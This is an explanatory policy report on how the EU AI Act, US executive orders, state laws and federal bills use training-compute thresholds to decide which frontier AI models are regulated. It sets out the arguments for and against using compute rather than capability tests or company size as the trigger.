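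The notification has to state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Although the figure is given to two digits, the true amount may differ from the estimate by up to 30 per cent of that estimate. If a provider reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta gave for Llama 3.1 405B, the true amount could be between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25. The description of the method allows the Commission to compare one company's figure with another's.

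### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category despite the compute used to train it. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, including its architecture, number of parameters, training data and training techniques. A provider that contests the classification may therefore reveal far more than one that accepts it.

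The Commission compares the provider's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one far above it, because the Commission considers the distance from the threshold. Safety measures do not help the provider's case, because the Commission reasons that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

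The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider for failing to notify.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies train an existing model further. The original model's compute counts toward their total, so even light fine-tuning could put that total above 10^25 FLOP. To keep ordinary fine-tuning out of the rules, the guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

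A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 30 times what Meta used to fine-tune the model on example answers. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the compute originally used to train it must notify the European Commission, just as an original developer would.

The test requires the modifier to know how much compute the original developer used, which many developers keep secret. If the modifier does not know the amount and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a modified systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. This substitute can be much stricter than the normal test. For example, if the original model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knew the figure could use ten times as much compute before it became a provider.

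The rule is based on the assumption that adding a little compute changes a model's abilities only a little. Reasoning models make that less certain. The post-training that produced DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 20 per cent of the compute, so another company doing the same work would have stayed below the rule's one-third threshold.

### Confidentiality, enforcement and changes to the threshold

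Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidentiality of trade secrets and other business information they receive under the Act. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's presence on the list does not prove that its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission may have designated it on other grounds. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on, but it covers data and copyright rather than compute. European law therefore gives officials compute figures that outside researchers cannot see.

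The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so providers can expect questions about the figures they report.

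The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. The 10^23 threshold is easier to change because it exists only in the guidelines.

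### The American reporting order of 2023

The United States had a federal reporting duty before the EU's took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to demand information from industry. The duty applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

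Companies above these thresholds had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not list the amount of training compute separately. Officials could have asked for it under training activities, but a company could report that it was training a covered model without stating the amount of compute.

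The order was more specific about hardware, requiring anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. Reaching it would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their 16-bit peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A government can use the reported total to estimate what a company could train, but not what it has trained or how it divides the machines between training and serving customers.

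In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned these duties into regular quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order on advanced AI security invites developers to give the government early access to their models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, that order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

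### California, New York and Illinois

The states kept the 10^26 figure but did not require developers to report training to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's legal database, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or similar changes. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to use that much compute, so the threshold can apply months before the model exists.

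Before or when it releases a frontier model, the developer has to publish a transparency report. The report must cover:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces
- its intended uses and any restrictions on them

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish a framework for managing these risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these provisions requires developers to report a compute figure, publicly or confidentially.

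Developers may volunteer a compute figure, but little in the public record since the law took effect suggests that the reports have made such figures common knowledge. Outsiders were still overestimating Anthropic's compute totals in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish corrected them.

His statement that most of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP implies that SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models, if Anthropic counts compute as the statute does. A company can publish a report anyway, so a published report does not show that a model is above the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

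New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes its safety disclosures and incident reports as similar to those in California's law, and says it adds a new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. This specialised office could examine how a company decided whether its model was above 10^26 operations, but the law does not require the company to file the calculation.

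Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of whether developers follow their own frontier AI safeguards. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors could review compute records, for example if a developer's safety plan schedules new tests according to how much training a model has had. But they can complete the audit without checking total training compute when the plan does not depend on it.

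### The FRONTIER Act

The most prominent federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, follows the state model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It developed from their broader Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that already used the 10^26 threshold, according to the research group Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with the state laws, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

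The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts the original run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in almost the same words as California's law. Compute alone decides who is a frontier developer. Money then decides how many duties the developer has:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.
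- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Rep. Obernolte's office lists "model cards" among the bill's requirements, and some model cards do give compute information. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, for example, listed GPU-hours. But the bill's list of contents for the report covers release dates, languages, types of output, uses, restrictions and risk assessments, not compute. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department, giving the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people, but no compute figure.

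The bill prohibits knowingly false statements in a transparency report, but only on subjects the report must cover. Compute is not one of them, so a developer that voluntarily included an invented figure for total training compute would not violate that provision, though other laws against deceptive statements might apply.

The government could still obtain compute figures indirectly. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and very large ones a licensed verification organisation, and both would have access to all the records they reasonably need. The Commerce Department could also add items to the reports that developers file after a serious safety incident. However, the bill would not require developers to routinely report how much compute they used for each model, so the department would have to rely on them to recognise when they had passed the threshold.

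The bill would let Commerce raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Under the bill, the threshold should cover all models that present catastrophic risk and no others, and officials should consider advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware brings more models above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which may be a reason to lower it. Commerce would need Congress to make that second change.

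### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a possible December floor vote on a package of AI bills. The article also says the bill sets duties according to what a system can do, which is misleading because the bill classifies models by compute and companies by money.

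After Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for using AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

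Trahan's outline of 19 November would also let stricter state laws stand. The bill's July version would instead stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of that clause. Under the November outline, a state could probably require developers to report their compute, which the July text would probably prevent.

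Trahan had not released the full wording by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Published accounts of her outline describe no change to the 10^26 threshold, but that number is already in dispute. In October, the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill that would lower it to 10^25 and that he attributed to Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

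The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill that would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order the shutdown of dangerous systems, measures compute in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The equivalent in FLOP would rise whenever chips became cheaper to rent, without any decision by Congress or a regulator.

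The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closer to a duty to report. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and information about their training. That information could include total training compute, which would go to the agency and not to the public.

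## The case for using training compute to decide which models regulators examine

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that regulators cannot examine every new model closely, so they need a quick way to choose which ones to examine. They openly say that compute is a poor measure of danger, but argue that nothing else works as well for making this choice before a model exists.

Heim and Koessler made the fullest version of the argument in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law review article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion from a similar list of properties. Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 essay in Transformer, makes the argument more briefly and combatively. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just vetoed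 SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a compute threshold, and had questioned whether regulation should be based on computation and cost at all, rather than on an evaluation of a system's actual risks.

### Why compute and not something better

The case depends on scaling laws, which link training compute to prediction error and, more loosely, to capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people.

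Models' abilities do not improve steadily with compute. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and still larger models recovered on only some of those. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly. But a regulator deciding which models to test first needs only a rough ordering, and in 2024 compute provided one. The Transformer essay points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. They also came in generations. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and took similar amounts of compute, so a regulator could set a threshold between one generation and the next.

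Testing models directly would rank them better than training compute does. But a regulator can learn a model's training compute earlier, and compute is harder to manipulate than test results.

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and the number of users, another proposed trigger for examination, is unknown until after release. An early estimate also allows precautions during training, such as stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters.

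Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate at little expense, and it keeps its meaning from year to year, whereas benchmarks go out of date as models master them. A company trying to escape regulation might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark and leave the model almost as useful, but if it cut training compute while keeping the same design and algorithms, it would get a worse model. Better algorithms do weaken the link between compute and capability, but Heim and Koessler regard them as gradual progress, not evasion. Distillation is a harder case for them, since a student model's figure omits the compute used to train its teacher.

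Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle confirm the training compute a developer reports. The Transformer essay adds that a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of getting caught.

Finally, training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that pre-training alone costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that rental price optimistic, and their totals also imply that the chips run at about 70 per cent of their 16-bit peak. At 40 per cent, the totals would be closer to $13 million and $130 million. Even at the lower estimates, a university department or a company with a few employees is unlikely to exceed a threshold set at either level by accident.

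Heim and Koessler recommend measuring only pre-training compute, a simpler count than that of the EU and California, which also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later stages use little compute, and that developers fine-tune the same base model many times. The second reason has weakened since developers began to train reasoning models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a little post-training can have a large effect, and cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. They would allow for this by lowering the threshold, perhaps about tenfold, rather than by changing the count.

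### Choosing what to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds propose a system with two stages. Regulators would first use training compute to select which models to examine, then decide what each developer must do based on tests and risk assessments. A large model that tests show to be harmless could then be sold without further restrictions.

Heim and Koessler derive this from a general rule about regulation. A crude measure should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying an authority and testing the model. Regulators should have better evidence before they restrict a model. Heim and Koessler make an exception for a few precautions, including security against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration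 of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires special risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though some platforms of that size may be harmless.

The same reasoning limits what regulators should use training compute to decide. A biased hiring tool can harm applicants even if the model behind it is small, and a model of any size can infringe copyright. Heim and Koessler would leave such problems to rules that apply regardless of training compute, and they expect most AI law to be of that kind.

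Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. But they suggest that courts and regulators could use compute even where no threshold exists, for example as a sign that a developer should have foreseen a harm. That comes close to using compute to measure risk. It is much less suitable for that, because two developers may use the same amount of compute but take very different care over what their models can do.

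The Transformer essay argues that critics of using compute have not addressed what their proposal would cost. If regulators instead measured dangerous capabilities directly, every developer of a new model would have to pay for expensive tests, including thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk. Only large companies could easily afford this, so a rule meant to be more accurate would favour them. The argument works against a plan to test every model, but less well against a cheap preliminary test or a rule that selects companies by size.

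### Harmless models above the line, dangerous ones below it

Any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering it leads to more unnecessary examinations, and raising it lets more dangerous models through. In a two-stage system, tests will probably show that a harmless model above the threshold is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that the threshold misses, so the mistake may not come to light until the model has done damage.

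Suppose that examining a model costs $1 million, that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage if nobody examined it, and that an examination would prevent the damage half the time. Examining a model is then worth the money if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that it is dangerous. That justifies a low threshold, even though many examinations would find nothing. If the law also demands audits and security work that bring the cost to $20 million, the chance has to be more than 1 in 25. Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold.

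Defenders therefore tolerate a lot of unnecessary testing, but only up to a point. The Transformer essay concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter would miss, but still considers the filter worth having. To reduce the misses, it suggests that a law could count the compute used in reinforcement learning, or even in inference, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The essay calls this last idea a fudge, because someone would first have to find out how well the smaller model performs, which is the work the threshold was supposed to avoid.

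Training compute works least well as a filter for specialised biological models, such as those that predict the structure of proteins. These models need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. The quality of the data also affects their abilities much more than it does for general models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a separate threshold for biological models, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, makes sense.

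### How many models each line catches

In July 2024 very few models were above either main threshold. Heim and Koessler found that Inflection-2, from the American company Inflection, was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP. According to outside estimates, Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 were also above that threshold, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP. One biological model had probably passed the 10^23 threshold in the Biden order.

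A fixed threshold covers more models over time. The compute used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 20 months. If that continued, the largest runs grew almost 30-fold between July 2024 and the end of November 2026, to between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Smaller developers can also afford more compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP halves in about that time.

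Not every developer followed the trend. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the American threshold would exclude most of a leading company's new models, even though its largest competitors' models may be well above it.

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places where a regulator could set a threshold. The second column gives their 2024 ranges. The third column gives ranges ten times higher, because the frontier has moved to about 10^27 FLOP.

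| Position of the threshold | Range in 2024 | Range with leading models near 10^27 | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^27 to 10^28 | The next models may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 | Current models may show warning signs, and governments may want to check what companies say about them |
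| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 | It leaves a wide margin of safety while people are still learning what existing models can do |

In 2024, a threshold of 10^25 selected the most advanced models in the world. By late 2026, it was at the bottom of the range that Heim and Koessler call very cautious and think most likely to burden developers of harmless models. They would raise or lower the threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and so is a society that adapts too slowly to what the models can do. LawAI, the legal research institute where several of Pistillo's co-authors work, expects any threshold to become obsolete and wants legislators to make it easy to update.

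### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

The disagreement over where to set the threshold became public in the autumn of 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which sets out the duties it thinks governments should impose on frontier developers. It proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the one in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic says the scope reflects its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but does not show a calculation.

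In September, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting their preferred evaluators to "police competitors who aren’t even at the frontier", in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). In October, according to 24/7 Wall St., he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but he conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

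He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) paraphrases his argument. The proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so it could cover developers of much less capable systems. Safety rules carry fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a small firm or an independent developer, so the rules could protect the companies that are already ahead.

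The argument about fixed costs is plausible. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator, maintain a security programme and certify each year that they have followed their own safety framework. A start-up that had spent $13 million on a training run would find this expensive.

But the framework would not apply to that start-up. A company is covered only if it develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and also meets one of two financial conditions:

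- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation
- it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The claim that the June framework burdens small and independent developers is wrong. A firm with $40 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending would have no duties under the framework, whether its model took 3 × 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, puts some duties on every developer above its compute threshold, including small companies. Anthropic did not add the financial conditions in response to Sacks. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic proposal, from July 2025, that would have applied to companies with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending.

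Sacks may have been referring to Anthropic's draft bill, which is separate from the framework and which Politico reported on in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill represents the framework's proposals, but the article's summary of the bill mentions neither a compute threshold nor a minimum company size. In a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language and added that it left out some of what the company would eventually like to see in law. If the financial conditions were among the omissions, Sacks's objection would hold for the bill.

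His October prediction that the rules would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley is harder to dismiss. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 FLOP, and over time the financial conditions will largely determine which companies are covered. The framework does not define revenue derived from AI. If most software comes to include AI, many established software companies could have $500 million a year in such revenue. The framework also does not specify whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model has developed a model above the threshold. Under the EU's counting rules, the original model's compute counts toward such a company's total. The companies covered would be large businesses, not start-ups, but they could be far from the frontier.

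The criteria could also change. Anthropic wants a government agency to review them at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion. It also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense because dangerous models may take less compute to train. A review could raise or lower the thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, at least one early critic rejected the FRONTIER Act, which appeared in July, because a regulator could move its thresholds. That bill prohibits lowering the compute threshold, a rule Anthropic's framework lacks.

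The duties are growing too, which makes the choice of threshold more important. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which include risk assessments before training, evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. These measures would cost far more than a notification and a round of tests. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, they should apply to fewer models than a duty to report does, or only to models that have already shown dangerous abilities in testing.

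The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic over small companies reflects a deeper disagreement about how to set the threshold. Sacks compares a model with the most advanced ones, so in his view a model a hundred times smaller than the leaders does not belong under frontier rules. Anthropic considers how much training a dangerous model needs, and on that view a model at 10^25 FLOP does not become safer because a competitor trains one at 10^27. The EU's AI Act combines both ideas, because it addresses systemic risk but defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Transformer essay proposes settling the matter by testing the models just above the threshold and raising it if none proves dangerous. This would require first testing models near 10^25 FLOP, including some from companies far from the frontier.

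## The case for using capabilities or company size instead

Critics of compute thresholds mainly argue that any fixed number of operations is a poor basis for law, because the relation between operations and harm keeps changing. Moving the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^26, or back, would not answer that criticism.

Sara Hooker makes this case at length in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, she headed the research lab at Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) condenses her essay for policymakers, so the two documents are one argument from a company with a stake in the rules.

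### The objection to a fixed number

Hooker accepts fixed limits on things that change slowly. For example, doctors give extra care to babies below a set birth weight, and police enforce a set blood alcohol limit. But training compute changes quickly, and a few models use far more of it than all the rest. What developers can achieve with a given amount of compute also changes whenever they find cleaner data, a better architecture or a better training method. A threshold that suits one year's models may therefore be badly placed for the next year's.

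Much of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Over about two years, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Some of these small models beat far larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. But this comparison is based on parameters rather than operations, the measure used in the laws, and developers often train small models on an unusually large amount of text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a lot for a model of its size. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from longer training.

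Cohere argues that more compute does not always make a model more capable, and that a more capable model is not always more dangerous. On the second point, it compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same power might run through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do little harm, while a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes can do a lot. Hooker adds that safety training can make one model much safer than another that used the same compute.

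Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this objection, because they want to use compute only to choose which models to examine. The objection is stronger against laws that impose expensive duties on developers simply because a model exceeds the threshold.

A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. Multilingual models need extra compute for each language, so a developer that serves many languages may reach the threshold before one that builds an equally good English model. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of model also has problems. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold in President Biden's 2023 order by a factor of about six without posing a clearly greater risk than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided that threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of its training data.

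Reasoning models have further weakened the relation between training compute and capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that letting a model below the threshold use much more computation for each answer may raise it to the level of models above the threshold, although a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. If a threshold included this computation, whether a model crossed it would depend on how people use the model, which a developer can hardly know when training starts.

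Some of the 2024 criticism is now out of date. Hooker complained that no rule specified how to count operations, for example in mixture-of-experts models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines now do so in some detail, though the American laws give much less. She also warned that thresholds could have no practical effect, since no released model had reached 10^26 operations, but leading models are now near 10^27.

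Her complaint that governments never justified their thresholds is harder to answer. Cohere quotes the Commission's reason for choosing 10^25, which was that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough. That was a good reason to examine the most advanced models of 2023, but it does not explain why the same threshold should apply to models that take a hundredth of the compute of today's leaders.

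### The veto of SB 1047

This criticism reached California's governor in September 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to assess the model before release, withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and hire an outside auditor every year.

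In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

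He also called for adaptability, and the bill was more adaptable than he suggested in his message. From 2027, a state agency could have replaced the 10^26 figure with another number. But it could not have removed the $100 million condition, so a cheap, dangerous model, the case that worried Newsom, would still have been outside the law.

Newsom's message does not explain how the state would find the small models that need evaluation. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but mainly requires developers to publish information. The veto and the signing are easier to reconcile if his real objection was to basing heavy duties on a crude measure, which Heim and Koessler also oppose.

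### What California's experts recommended

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to study how the state should approach AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any particular bill. The report advises legislators to choose thresholds that fit a law's purpose. For example, an exemption meant to protect start-ups should depend on company size, and a rule against misuse should depend on what the model can do.

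| What the trigger measures | Example for AI | Similar rule in another field | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Employees or revenue | US businesses with ten or fewer employees are exempt from some injury records | Before training |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US air-pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
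| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should never use training compute alone. If legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues' reasons largely match Hooker's, but they add that compute does not show how a model is distributed or how widely the economy adopts it.

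This is close to what Heim and Koessler propose, so critics and defenders disagree less about compute than the titles of their papers suggest. Cohere also wants other measures to complement compute and says that thresholds have some merit. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether anything besides compute should be able to trigger an examination.

Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check if a company meets a trigger. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance," in which companies disclosed nothing and outsiders could not tell whether those companies had to. The same could happen with a compute threshold if developers do not have to report their totals.

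### Capability tests

Capability tests measure more directly than compute does whether a model can do what legislators worry about, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Hooker proposes that governments name the risks that concern them, choose specialised benchmarks for those risks, and combine the results with a measure of general performance in a single index.

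However, the results come too late to trigger precautions at the start of training. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of rules on training data. A developer can hardly follow such rules if it learns only after release that they applied.

Testing also costs money, and SB 1047 would have made the developer pay. The Transformer essay proposes limiting that cost by using compute to decide where to aim tests. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to ask which kind of threshold is better, because they see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds.

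Hooker suggests instead that regulators rank each year's models on an index and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody would have to revise the threshold as models improved. She compares it to the EU's poverty-risk threshold, which is 60 per cent of median income and so rises with incomes. Each kind of model could have its own ranking. Much of the ranking could be based on cheap benchmarks, since developers already run many of them to advertise their models.

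Hooker expects a percentile threshold to give regulators a predictable number of models, but it fixes only the share. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5 to 10 per cent is 10 to 20 models. If regulators also have to count 4,000 fine-tuned variants posted online, that number rises to 210 to 420. A developer also could not be sure of its model's rank until competitors had released theirs.

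A ranking also selects the year's strongest models whether or not any of them is dangerous, and a model does not become less useful to a terrorist because better ones exist. If a quarter of the year's models could help someone build a weapon, examining only the top tenth would miss most of them.

Capability test results also depend on how much computing power is used to run the model. A model may fail a task when a tester gives it a few minutes, but succeed for a determined user with better tools and a thousand times the computation. Success on a dangerous task is therefore more informative than failure. Bommasani and colleagues regard tests as promising for safety policy, but say that people still have to agree on which ones to trust.

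### The federal government's classified tests

The United States government adopted a capability trigger in June 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention training compute. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making the determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline for that definition at 1 August 2026.

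Under the voluntary framework that the order calls for, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The results can therefore be available before release, though only after much of the training is done.

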